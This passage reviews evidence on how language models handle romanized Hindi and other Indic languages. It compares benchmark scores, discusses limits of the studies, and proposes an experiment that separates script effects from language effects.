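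Newer models also have trouble with romanized text, though most of the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of script. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on instructions that mix English with romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed versions, averaged over the four languages. Because these figures compare English with mixed text, the drop could come from the languages, the mixing or the spelling. The translation scores Verma and colleagues collected compare the two scripts of Hindi directly, but for older and smaller models.

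Writing romanized Hindi is a separate skill. In *The Invisible Gap*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 produced no invalid responses in Hindi, while Gemini 2.5 Flash included native-script characters in 8 of its 142 responses. A native speaker gave a sample of the four models' Hindi responses an average of 9.42 out of 12 points. With only one rater and no Devanagari version for comparison, this score can't show how much quality the models lose by switching scripts. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that models could write fluent mixtures of Hindi and English, but that none consistently used Latin letters.

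Romanized text doesn't always lower performance. Pant and colleagues cite RomanSetu, a method in which English-centered models given romanized input matched native-script performance on a range of tasks. How a model learned from romanized text may therefore matter more than the script. To measure the effect of romanization for Hindi, a researcher could give a model the same questions in English, in Hindi written in Devanagari, and in Hindi written in Latin letters as several people would type it. Asking for answers in digits would keep the output language from affecting the score.
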